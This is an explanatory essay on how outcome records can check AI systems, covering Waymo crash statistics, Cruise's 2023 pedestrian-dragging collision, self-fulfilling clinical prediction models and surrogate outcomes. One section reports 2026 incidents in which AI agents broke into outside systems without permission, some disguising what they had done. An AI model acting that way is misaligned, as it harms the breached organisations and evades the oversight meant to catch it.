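By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, just short of the 275 million in the RAND calculation. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human driving over that distance would result in about three deaths. The RAND calculation requires a record without deaths, but Waymo doesn't report deaths separately from other cases of "serious injury or worse". The company says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths. The national rate is also only a rough standard, since it includes country roads and motorways, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets.

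Injuries are much more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to measure their rate. Waymo's human comparison group has 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, and by the rule of three, about 14 million miles without a serious crash would be enough to show a lower rate. Two recent studies compare Waymo with human drivers, one by the company and one by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation.

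| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | about 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Comparison group | Human drivers in the same areas, excluding motorways, weighted towards the streets where Waymo drives most | Human drivers in the same places and years, 222 billion miles |
| Main result | 82% fewer crashes with an injury, 95% fewer with a serious injury or death | 68% fewer crashes that a person would typically report to the police, 81% fewer with an injury |
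| Source of crash data | Waymo's mandatory reports to the federal road safety regulator, plus police reports for serious injuries | Companies' mandatory reports to the same regulator |
| Source of mileage | Waymo | Waymo |

The 95% figure rests on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer than expected, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. A count of 3 is plausible for any true average between about 0.6 and 8.8, so the real reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Even 85% would be a large difference from human drivers, and chance seems unlikely to explain it.

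Differences in reporting could be a more serious problem. A robotaxi company must report minor crashes that an ordinary driver would not, so a raw comparison would make robotaxis look worse than they are. Waymo corrects the human injury figures by assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. If we instead assume that drivers report every injury crash, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes falls from 82% to about 74%, so a mistake in the correction can't explain the result.

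Some of Waymo's cars also drive empty, so nobody inside can get hurt. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and there were also 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed. This second measurement is useful because it doesn't depend on whether anyone complained of pain. Waymo can't adjust for differences in the time of day with the available mileage data. The comparison group also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and a careful, sober driver would be harder to beat.

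IIHS had no part in building the cars, but its researchers had to interpret many of the crash reports. They removed hundreds of duplicates, along with incidents that were not really crashes, and then judged which of the remaining 736 a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted a crash if an airbag had deployed, for example, but not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Only 22% qualified, and 64 of those involved a Waymo without a human driver.

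The two studies differ most for San Francisco, where IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes with an injury. Both could be right, because they cover different years and kinds of crash, and Waymo's weighting raises the human crash rate used for comparison if its cars spend more time in dangerous parts of the city. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than human drivers', but the sample was small.

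Neither study is fully independent of Waymo, because the company reports both the crashes and the miles. Crashes with injuries would be difficult to hide for long, because they usually involve other people, and police or hospitals may keep their own records. The mileage is easier to misstate. No law requires Waymo to publish it, and other companies do not publish theirs. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes by the robotaxi company Cruise, but without the mileage nobody can say whether that was a good record. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said current data collection was not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

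### The Cruise collision of October 2023

To learn why a system failed, investigators need a detailed record of a particular case, which crash rates don't provide. Few cases are as well documented as the collision that ended Cruise's service in San Francisco. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to conduct a technical investigation and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what the company knew and whom it told. It filed both reports with a California regulator, with parts of the technical report blacked out (Cruise, 2024).

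At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street against the signal. She had passed through the lane of a driverless Cruise car and stopped in the next lane when a Nissan with a human driver hit her. The impact threw her in front of the Cruise car, which struck her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour, before stopping again.

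The car moved the second time because its software had misclassified the collision. The software calculated the point of impact from the objects it had been tracking just before the collision. The woman was lying so close to the car that its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, detected only one raised leg. From this partial track, the software placed her at the side of the car and recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side impact the car was supposed to pull over into the outermost lane.

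The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane. The software therefore did not classify the spot as a suitable place to stop, and the car moved on, dragging a woman along the street. Exponent found no broken sensor or computer fault that could have contributed. The dragging resulted from the combination of parts that each worked as designed.

One of the car's cameras had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected them but didn't identify or follow them. The car stopped because of a much simpler measurement, the rotation of its wheels. Her body resisted the car's movement, and one wheel turned by a different amount from the others. After a few seconds, the software treated the mismatch as a problem with the vehicle and stopped the car, which might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The wheel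 sensors didn't depend on the mistaken track, so they could reveal that something was wrong, although the software never identified the cause.

Exponent says in its summary that the car might not have been able to avoid the first impact with the woman even if it had reacted when the Nissan did. Koopman (2024), an outside critic, uses details from the same report in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* to argue that the car could have stopped in time by braking as soon as she entered its lane. She was then about 21.5 feet ahead, and the car was moving at 18.4 miles per hour. Stopping in that distance would have required a deceleration of about half of gravity, or somewhat more allowing for a delay in the brakes. A car can usually do that on a dry road, so Koopman's argument is plausible. He also notes that the car had more than doubled its speed while she was still crossing its lane, because it predicted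 that she would be gone by the time it arrived.

Exponent and Koopman agree about the car's second movement. Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman thinks the car should at least have waited for the remote staff who could see through its cameras. The staff connected within about five seconds, but the car was already moving. Koopman advises readers to assume that both commissioned reports put Cruise in the best possible light.

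### Which records corrected Cruise's account

The software's mistake was unintentional and there was physical evidence of it at the scene, but Cruise still took hours to understand what had happened. The company's first video of the crash, 14 seconds long, showed the Nissan hitting the woman but ended before the Cruise car dragged her. The fire department had found her under the Cruise car but didn't mention the Nissan, so early news reports blamed the robotaxi for the whole accident. Cruise's managers spent the night trying to correct those reports. They were right about the Nissan, but their own account was also incomplete.

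Several records could have corrected theirs. Cruise's filing allows us to put them in order:

| Time | Record | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Within seconds | Data sent to remote staff in Arizona | Nobody passed on the dragging to the incident team |
| By about 10:30 p.m. | A contractor at the scene found blood two to three car lengths behind the car | He photographed it, but the pictures reached the company database only at 2:23 a.m. |
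| 2:14 a.m. | A 45-second video from nine cameras, including the dragging | Employees received no notice of it until 6:28 a.m. |
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer's reading of the data sent to Arizona | He told the incident channel that the car had moved with the woman underneath |

The video was delayed because the system marked collision footage as urgent and processed it first, but notified people only after it had processed everything else from the car. A complete recording of the outcome was on Cruise's computers for over four hours while employees argued about a shorter one. The car and its instruments had met premise 2 well enough by then. The problem was in the last steps of the measurement chain, where a person had to look at the recording.

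After 3:45 a.m., the delay was no longer an accident. More than a hundred employees, including senior managers, learned of the dragging that morning, but the communications team kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the woman. Cruise showed or tried to show officials the full video, but it did not point out the dragging in its first meetings with its main regulators. Bad internet connections may have prevented some of those regulators from seeing the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone set out to mislead the regulators. The first public report of the dragging seems to have been a *Forbes* article on 6 October, based on what a local politician had told the reporter. California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October.

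On the afternoon after the crash, the safety engineers also asked whether Cruise should take its cars off the road until it had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, called the collision an extremely rare "edge case", and he and a colleague decided against it because of the fleet's overall record. The fleet had driven over five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. By the rule of three, this shows only that the rate of such injuries was below about 0.6 per million miles. Human drivers in Waymo's cities injure pedestrians in about 0.34 crashes per million miles, so they would have had an 18% chance of driving five million miles without injuring one. The record was therefore weak evidence that Cruise's cars were any safer than human drivers around pedestrians. It was no evidence of how the cars behaved after hitting a pedestrian, because none of them had hit one before. Cruise later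 recalled 950 vehicles.

### How long it took to notice four AI intrusions

*Detection lag* is the time between when an AI causes harm and when someone able to act recognizes it. For Cruise's incident team it was about six hours, although a contractor had seen the blood much earlier. In 2026 several AI agents broke into computer systems without permission, and most of these break-ins took far longer to discover.

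OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found only four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably been responsible, and then moved to contain them. In the meantime, Hugging Face could defend its own servers but could not shut down OpenAI's agents.

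The other three cases took months to become known. On 30 July Anthropic announced that its models had breached three outside organisations during wrongly configured security tests, which went back to April. An incident at the Australian government's Medicare portal in June and Google's incident in May both became known in September.

Only the Hugging Face lag was a matter of days, and in that case the victim raised the alarm. Four cases are too few to show that victims notice faster than developers, and the Hugging Face attack was unusually conspicuous, with about 700 agents taking part, according to METR. The date a company announces a breach also gives only an upper limit on the lag, because its staff may have known for weeks.

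These agents were pursuing tasks, and some of those in the Hugging Face case tried to disguise what they had done. The cases are therefore evidence about detection lag, but not about how quickly people notice a purely undirected error. Such an error involves no attempt at concealment, which should make it easier to find, but it may never trip an alarm designed for intruders. The lag in Cruise's case was shorter than in any of the four, but a badly injured woman under a car is easier to notice than a copied file.

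The known lags are probably also too short on average, because they come only from incidents that somebody has noticed. If an agent broke into a system in September 2026 and nobody finds out for four months, the case will not appear on any list until January 2027.

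## When an AI system changes the outcomes it is judged by

A hospital can record every outcome accurately and still miss an AI system's error if the system's advice helped to produce the outcome. Suppose a model predicts that a patient in intensive care will die, and the doctors withdraw treatment because of the prediction. The patient dies and the prediction counts as correct, although the patient might have lived with treatment. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on such effects, uses this as one of its main examples.

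Premise 4, that using the AI does not change the outcomes in a way that hides the error, holds for a bolt in a testing machine. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction from the historian Yuval Noah Harari between things that don't react to predictions, such as the weather, and things that do, such as the price of oil. A forecast that oil will rise by $20 can prompt purchases that push the price past the forecast. Medicine and lending are more like the oil market. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) points out that refusing someone a loan because a model predicts bankruptcy may make bankruptcy more likely.

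A *self-fulfilling prediction* is a prediction whose use changes the outcome so that the prediction looks correct. This can happen without deception and even when every measurement is accurate.

### A model that withholds radiotherapy from the wrong patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise the centre to use it less. The centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest, for whom the side effects seem more justifiable. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so only those with slow-growing tumours now get radiotherapy. But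 fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has stopped treating the patients who benefited and still treats those who don't.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the case. The centre sees 1,000 patients before it adopts the model and 1,000 similar patients afterwards.

| | Before: all treated | After: only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow tumours, alive at six months | 350 of 500 (70%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |
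| Fast tumours, alive at six months | 250 of 500 (50%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |
| All patients, alive at six months | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
| The model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The AUC, or *area under the curve*, is a common measure of how well a model tells two kinds of patient apart. Pick one survivor and one patient who died, both at random. The AUC is the probability that the model gave the survivor the better prognosis, counting a tie as half. A model that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. When a model sorts patients into only two groups, the AUC is the average of two shares, the share of survivors who were in the good-prognosis group and the share of deaths that were in the poor-prognosis group:

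before: ½ (350/600 + 250/400) ≈ 0.60

after: ½ (350/500 + 350/500) = 0.70

A hundred more patients died under the new rule, and the model's score improved because all of them had a poor prognosis. Suppose the centre had instead treated only the fast tumours. Radiotherapy does nothing for the slow ones in this example, so 600 patients would still have survived, with half as much radiotherapy. The AUC would have stayed at 0.60, so a centre that chose between the two rules by AUC would pick the one under which more patients die.

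### What a rising or falling score means

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model *harmful* if using it leaves some group of patients worse off than under the old treatment rule. They call it *self-fulfilling* if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors act on it. Their main result is that a model can be both, which they prove for a simple setting. In that setting, doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. The model divides patients into two groups, and doctors then treat only one of them. The mix of patients stays the same.

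If doctors reserve treatment for patients with a good prognosis, the model is self-fulfilling whenever the treatment harms neither prognosis group. It is also harmful if the patients who lose the treatment were benefiting from it. A hospital that starts to ration an effective treatment by prognosis meets both conditions. Neither condition depends on the model's accuracy on past patients, so even an excellent validation study does not rule out this harm. In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling models without assuming extreme effects, and some of these models gained more than 0.1 in AUC. Such models could occur even when the treatment worked about equally well in both groups.

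Whether a change in AUC is good news depends on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now:

| Treated before | Treated with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with a good prognosis | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Patients with a good prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

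Few real hospitals fit this table exactly, because doctors usually treated some patients and not others before the model arrived, and most models use many features. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave those cases to later work. But doctors do use prognosis to guide treatment, which is the practice that worries them. In small-cell lung cancer, for example, doctors use prognostic scores such as the Manchester score to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. This doesn't show that the scores have harmed anyone.

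### A calibrated model that changes nothing

A second common test is *calibration*. A model is calibrated if, among the patients to whom it gives a 70% chance of survival, 70% survive. The tumour model was calibrated on past patients. After the centre adopts it, the model still predicts 50% survival for patients with fast tumours, but only 30% survive. This test shows that something has changed, but van Amsterdam and colleagues note that researchers assess calibration much less often than measures such as the AUC.

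They also prove that a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has made no difference. For each group of patients,

change in survival = (*t*_after − *t*_before) × (*s*_treated − *s*_untreated)

where *t* is 1 if doctors treat the group and 0 if they don't, and *s* is the group's survival rate with or without treatment. For the fast tumours the change is (0 − 1) × (0.5 − 0.3) = −0.2. If the model is calibrated both times, the change must be zero in every group. Then either doctors treat the group as before, or the treatment has no effect on it.

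A useful model should therefore lose its calibration, as will a harmful one, but the direction of the error can help to tell them apart. In the tumour example, fewer patients survive than the model predicted, which should alarm the centre. But the centre might reasonably suspect that its recent patients were sicker, and the usual response to poor calibration is to retrain the model on recent data. The retrained model would be calibrated again, but it would predict 30% survival for fast tumours, which would make the case for withholding radiotherapy from those patients look even stronger.

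Balcarcel and colleagues give a similar example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model gives certain transplant patients a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance. Without the machine these patients die, and after retraining on their deaths, the model gives similar patients a 0% chance. If ECMO improved enough to save such patients, the hospital would not find out, because none of them would receive it.

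Doctors could make this mistake long before they had AI, since a patient taken off treatment as a hopeless case usually dies. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* warns that widespread use of AI could spread the effect, and suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. It also proposes studying patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. That would help, but a doctor who ignores a bad prognosis may have seen a hopeful sign that the model missed. The treated patients would then do better than the untreated patients would have done with the same treatment.

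### When a successful warning looks like a mistake

The opposite happens when a prediction prevents the event it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns doctors when a patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is likely to suffer a severe drop in blood pressure. Suppose half the patients on a ward have a 40% risk of such a drop and the other half have a 10% risk. The model identifies the high-risk patients, the doctors treat them early, and their risk also falls to 10%. Events fall from 25 to 10 per 100 patients. But because both groups now have the same rate of events, the model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. A hospital that stopped using the model because of its lower AUC would have 15 more events per 100 patients.

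Schools have the same difficulty. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes school districts in the United States that predict which pupils will fail to graduate and then give them extra help. When a pupil graduates because of this help, the prediction looks wrong.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, examine what happens if developers then retrain the model on the new data. The retrained model estimates each patient's risk assuming that doctors are still acting on the old model, which is false once the new model replaces it. Liley and colleagues compare this to flu vaccination. If a high risk of flu leads most people to get vaccinated, flu becomes rarer, and someone who looked only at the new figures might conclude that vaccination was no longer necessary. Similarly, if doctors learn from a model that a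 drug puts patients in hospital and stop prescribing it to them, a model fitted to the later data will underestimate the drug's danger.

On the sepsis ward, the retrained model would give every patient a 10% risk. The doctors would then stop giving the high-risk half early treatment, those patients' risk would return to 40%, and the next retrained model would issue the warnings again. Liley and colleagues prove that repeated retraining can make the predictions alternate permanently between two values. The predictions can also settle if the doctors' response changes the risk less sharply.

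Settling down doesn't solve the problem, as an example from Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, shows. A patient has a 50% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with full treatment. Suppose that doctors treat in proportion to the score *z*, and that a score of 30% leads to half the full treatment. The risk after treatment is then

0.5 − ⅔ *z*

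and each retrained model predicts whatever risk its predecessor left behind. Starting from 50%, the scores for patients of this kind run 17%, 39%, 24%, 34% and so on, ever closer to 30%. At 30% the score is exactly right, because a patient with that score ends up with a 30% risk. But she gets only half the treatment. Her untreated risk of 50% would have called for five-sixths of it, and would have brought her risk down to 17%.

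Liley and colleagues also show that a better fitting method can lead to worse measured performance, because each model is evaluated on data that its predecessor has altered. A hospital might then reject an improvement because it seems to perform worse than the model already in use.

### How large the effect might be in hospitals

Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated these effects with data from 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarises their three scenarios.

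| Scenario | Effect |
|---|---|
| A hospital uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses a model that predicts kidney injury, then trains a new one that predicts death | The new model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

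Specificity is the share of patients without the event for whom the model raises no alarm, so lower specificity means more false alarms. Gotkine (2023), in *No Universally Effective Model-Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting*, adds that the figure for retraining applies when the model still predicts 90% of the deaths.

In the second scenario, the new model has never influenced anyone's care, but its training data are already affected. Doctors who prevent kidney injury also prevent some of the deaths that would have followed, so the records no longer show how dangerous the early signs were. Vaid's team at Mount Sinai in New York wants hospitals to track which patients a prediction has affected, according to the institution's statement *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* Girish Nadkarni, one of the senior researchers, says the results mean that predictive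 models need regular maintenance, not that they are unreliable.

These losses come from a simulation, so they depend on assumptions about how often doctors act on a warning and how often that saves the patient. The wide ranges suggest the damage can be anything from slight to severe. Vaid and colleagues recommend that developers run a separate simulation of the effects of updating for each hospital.

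There is much less evidence from real hospitals. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reports that many studies of deployed models only compare outcomes before and after adoption, and that only a handful are randomised, including a trial of an early-warning system called CONCERN. It also reports that many AI early-warning systems have not reduced deaths, and that some may lengthen stays in intensive care. Balcarcel and colleagues likewise find little evidence that accurate models have improved patients' outcomes. Self-fulfilling predictions may not be the cause, since staff may ignore the alerts or the available treatments may not work. Still, these findings show that accuracy is a poor guide to benefit. Measuring the benefit is also difficult once a hospital uses a model for every patient, because it has no similar patients left to show what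 would have happened without the model.

### Comparing care with and without the system

Hospitals can first run a model silently, recording its predictions without showing them to anyone who treats patients. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends this for measuring accuracy and estimating how many alerts staff would receive. The predictions can't affect the outcomes, so a silent run is a kind of held-out measurement. At the cancer centre, it would have shown that the model was well calibrated, with an AUC of 0.60, but it would not have revealed the later harm. Once doctors act on the predictions, an evaluation needs to test whether patients do better when doctors have the model than when they don't.

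Comparing survival before and after adoption would show the fall from 60% to 50%, but staffing, the mix of patients and other things also change over time. In their preprint, van Amsterdam and colleagues argue that the best experiment is a *cluster-randomised trial*, which assigns the model to doctors or hospitals at random. Randomising whole groups matters because a doctor who sees the score for some patients may learn what affects it and apply the same reasoning to the others.

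Such a trial needs many patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in survival from 60% to 50% at the usual 5% significance level, a trial that randomised individual patients would need about 385 in each arm. In a cluster trial, patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information. The required number grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) *r*

where *m* is the number of patients per doctor and *r* is the correlation between their outcomes. With 20 patients per doctor and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, and each arm needs about 750 patients. If survival fell by only 2 points, the trial would need about 25 times as many.

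Trials are also slow. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that planning, enrolment and analysis can take several years, by which time the model may be outdated. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* argues that a change in the definition of a disease in the middle of a trial would be catastrophic for the trial. Its example is sepsis, whose international definition changed in 2016. Models trained on the old definition perform erratically by the new one. But "catastrophic" seems too strong if the trial counts deaths, because the new definition would reach both arms at the same time and would not change how deaths are counted. It would do much more damage to a trial that counted cases of sepsis.

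Statistical methods can replace part of the experiment. A *prediction under intervention* model estimates what would happen to a patient with a given treatment, rather than just what will happen. At the cancer centre, it could have shown that radiotherapy added 20 points to survival for fast tumours and nothing for slow ones. Such models are best trained on randomised trials of the treatment. Training them on ordinary hospital records requires assuming that no unrecorded factor influenced both the doctors' treatment choices and the outcome, which is hard to verify.

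### A group of patients without a score

A trial shows whether a model helps, but developers will still need data unaffected by the model each time they update it. Liley and colleagues therefore suggest that hospitals keep a random group of patients for whom nobody computes a score. These patients get the standard care they would have had without the model, so their outcomes show how risky their condition is under that care. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues call this group a *holdout set*. They stress that patients who received a score but no treatment can't serve the same purpose. Doctors left them untreated partly because of the score, so they are not a random sample.

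The best size for the group depends on two costs. A larger group means that more people go without the score, but a smaller one makes the next version of the score less accurate for everyone else. If *N* is the total number of patients and *n* is the number without a score, the total cost is

*k*₁ *n* + *k*₂(*n*) (*N* − *n*)

where *k*₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score and *k*₂(*n*) is the average cost for a patient whose score developers trained on *n* people. Suppose *k*₂(*n*) = *c* + *a*/*n*, so that the score improves with more data but by less and less. Setting the derivative to zero gives

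*n* = √( *aN* / (*k*₁ − *c*) )

A health system with four times as many patients then needs a group only twice as large. A big system can therefore leave a much smaller fraction of its patients without a score than a small one can.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply their method to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. Doctors can use a score called ASPRE to decide which women should take aspirin to prevent it. For a population of 5 million with about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the team estimates the best group size at 10,271 women (90% interval 8,103 to 12,438). A second method, which makes fewer assumptions about how the score improves with more data, gives 13,313. Either figure is around 3% of the pregnancies. The team lacked the original ASPRE data and used synthetic data designed to resemble them, so the numbers are a demonstration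 and not a recommendation. The overall result changes little near the best size, and the team advises erring towards a group that is too large.

### The ethical objection

Doctors would be withholding a useful score from pregnant women to collect data. Some of those women would miss out on aspirin and develop a condition it might have prevented. Liley and colleagues acknowledge this drawback when they propose the idea.

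Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that the alternatives harm more people. If nobody updates the score, it becomes less accurate as the population changes. If developers retrain it on women who took aspirin because of the old score, it may dangerously underestimate the risk. Either way, the errors affect every future patient, not just a small group. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the total harm from these alternatives grows at least in proportion to the population size, *N*, while with a holdout set and suitably frequent updates it can grow as slowly as *N*^⅔.

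The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of how many more cases of pre-eclampsia the women in the group would have without a score. The paper gives the risk under standard care as 2.35% in one place and about 2.2% in another, and its projected total implies a risk of about 2.04% for women with a score. Among 10,271 women, the difference is between 15 and 35 additional cases over five years. By the same figures, the score prevents between about 600 and 1,200 cases in the whole population, even with the group in place. These risks are uncertain enough that the true numbers could lie well outside both ranges.

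A favourable total doesn't fully answer the objection, because the women who go without a score are not the ones who benefit from its next version. Selecting them at random at least spreads the burden fairly. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that in some settings it would be unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score, and that doctors there will have to use a less accurate one. They find withholding scores easier to justify for problems such as tooth decay, where standard care usually works and a missed case is rarely serious.

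The objection is strongest when a trial has already shown that the score helps. Without such a trial, nobody knows whether the patients in the group without scores are missing a benefit. At the cancer centre, patients without a score would have kept receiving radiotherapy, and 60% of them would have survived six months, compared with 50% of the patients whose treatment depended on the model.

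## Outcomes that arrive late

The cancer centre could have discovered its mistake within a year, because the outcome it cared about was survival at six months. Many outcomes take much longer. Premise 5 is that people learn the outcome while correction is still possible, but a long wait weakens the check even when people can still correct everything at the end.

### What a delay does to the check

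Suppose an AI system approves 1,000 coated bolts a month, and 2% of the coatings will fail. If a test reveals the bad coatings after a week, about five bad bolts are in use by then. If nobody finds out until the bolts rust two years later, 480 are in use. The delay also gives engineers fewer chances to improve the system. Over those two years, they could make 24 corrections with monthly results, each building on the last, but only one if results take two years.

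Causes also become harder to separate. By the time the rust appears, the factory may have changed its steel supplier, both winters may have been unusually wet, and the AI system may have had several updates. A record of which version approved each bolt would help separate the effects of the updates. Comparison with a batch that an inspector chose without the AI would help rule out the steel and the weather. But the engineer has to arrange both the record and the batch before she knows there is a problem.

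The result may also describe a system that nobody uses any more. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 between May and November 2025, roughly one every three months. The table shows how many new models would appear at that pace before each outcome is known.

| Outcome | Delay | New models in that time |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray pattern of a powder | 8 minutes | 0 |
| Deaths in a trial of heart drugs, 1987–1989 | 22 months | 7 |
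| Employment over the nine years after job training | 9 years | 36 |
| Effects of leaded petrol on a population | decades | 40 per decade |

Any detection lag, as in the AI break-ins of 2026, comes on top of these delays.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) shows how quickly a result can go out of date. It tracked developers who began using Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, within three weeks of its release. The tool's effect on their output fell and then levelled off under Opus 4 and 4.1, but rose sharply under Opus 4.5. A study that ended just before Opus 4.5 was released would have measured the earlier effect accurately but missed the rise. Old results still have some value, since a fault that comes from the training data may well persist in the next model, but someone has to test whether it does.

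### Leaded petrol

John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* gives leaded petrol as an example of a slow outcome. Adding a lead compound made engines run more smoothly, and this benefit was easy to demonstrate. The fuel went on sale in the United States in 1923 and began to be phased out there in the 1970s. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

Wentworth argues that laboratory tests of leaded fuel could not have revealed the problem, because they would have had to run for decades on a large scale. In effect, people ran that test by using the fuel. The harm was also hard to notice, he writes, because lead made people less intelligent and more aggressive, and such changes attract less attention than deaths.

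The history only partly fits his argument. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after exposure to the additive, and in 1925 public health experts warned at a federal conference that exhaust fumes might slowly poison the public. Some evidence arrived within two years. But the workers had absorbed far more lead than people in the street, so their deaths did not show how much harm small doses would do over many years, and defenders of the fuel could keep saying that nobody had proved such harm.

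One way to shorten the wait is to measure something that changes sooner, such as the amount of lead in people's blood.

### When an early measurement can replace a late one

A *surrogate outcome* is an early measurement that people use in place of a later outcome that matters more. Cancer researchers often measure tumour size because survival takes too long to observe. Schools may judge a new policy by test scores because they can't wait to see what pupils earn as adults.

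The usual standard for a valid surrogate comes from the statistician Ross Prentice, who published it in 1989. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, build their method on it. In words, once you know a patient's early measurement, learning whether she received the treatment tells you nothing more about her late outcome. In symbols:

P(late outcome | early measurement, treatment) = P(late outcome | early measurement)

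A valid surrogate must meet a much stricter condition than correlation with the later outcome. Suppose that bare steel bolts with more rust after one year are more likely to break within ten years. A factory then starts painting its bolts and sees no rust after a year. The paint may have protected the steel, or it may have hidden the rust. If it hid the rust, a painted bolt that looks clean is more likely to break than a bare bolt that looks clean. Knowing whether a bolt was painted would then help predict whether it will break, even after checking it for visible rust. Visible rust would therefore not be a valid surrogate for judging the paint, even if it predicts well which bare bolts will break.

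Athey and colleagues mention a similar doubt about schools. Smaller classes may raise pupils' later earnings partly through skills that standardised tests don't fully capture. If so, test scores would miss part of the benefit.

### Heart drugs that improved the surrogate and killed patients

After a heart attack, some patients have extra heartbeats that begin in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) explains that these extra beats are a risk factor for death and that doctors often treated them with drugs. Suppressing the beats seemed likely to save lives. Researchers tried to test this in the 1970s and 1980s, but according to Wiki Journal Club, their studies were too small to be conclusive.

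The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the surrogate on a larger scale. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* reports that 27 clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987. Each patient first tried the drugs openly, and only those in whom a drug improved the surrogate were then randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo. In April 1989 the organisers stopped two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients taking them were dying.

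Echt and colleagues report on 1,498 trial patients followed for an average of ten months. Of these, 432 received encainide and 425 its placebo, and 323 received flecainide and 318 its placebo.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
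| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one additional death for every 21 patients treated. If the drugs had affected survival only by suppressing extra beats, and fewer extra beats meant fewer deaths, the treated patients would have had a lower death rate. The drugs must have been killing patients in some other way, so the surrogate failed Prentice's condition. It also suggested a benefit when the drugs were harmful, which is worse than overstating a benefit.

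Other early signs would not have revealed the harm. Echt and colleagues found no difference between the groups in fainting, heart failure, angina, repeat heart attacks or several other non-fatal problems, and they could not explain the deaths. A doctor would have had little chance of noticing the harm in her own practice. Among 20 patients like these, she would expect one or two to die within ten months on the drugs and perhaps one without them, and a death soon after a heart attack would not surprise her.

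The delay therefore came partly from the lack of a large comparison, not only from the time the drugs took to do harm. In a second trial, of the remaining drug, moricizine, the harm appeared within two weeks, but it took a control group and more than a thousand patients to show it. In those two weeks, 17 of 665 patients who took the drug died or had cardiac arrests, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it.

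### Combining several early measurements

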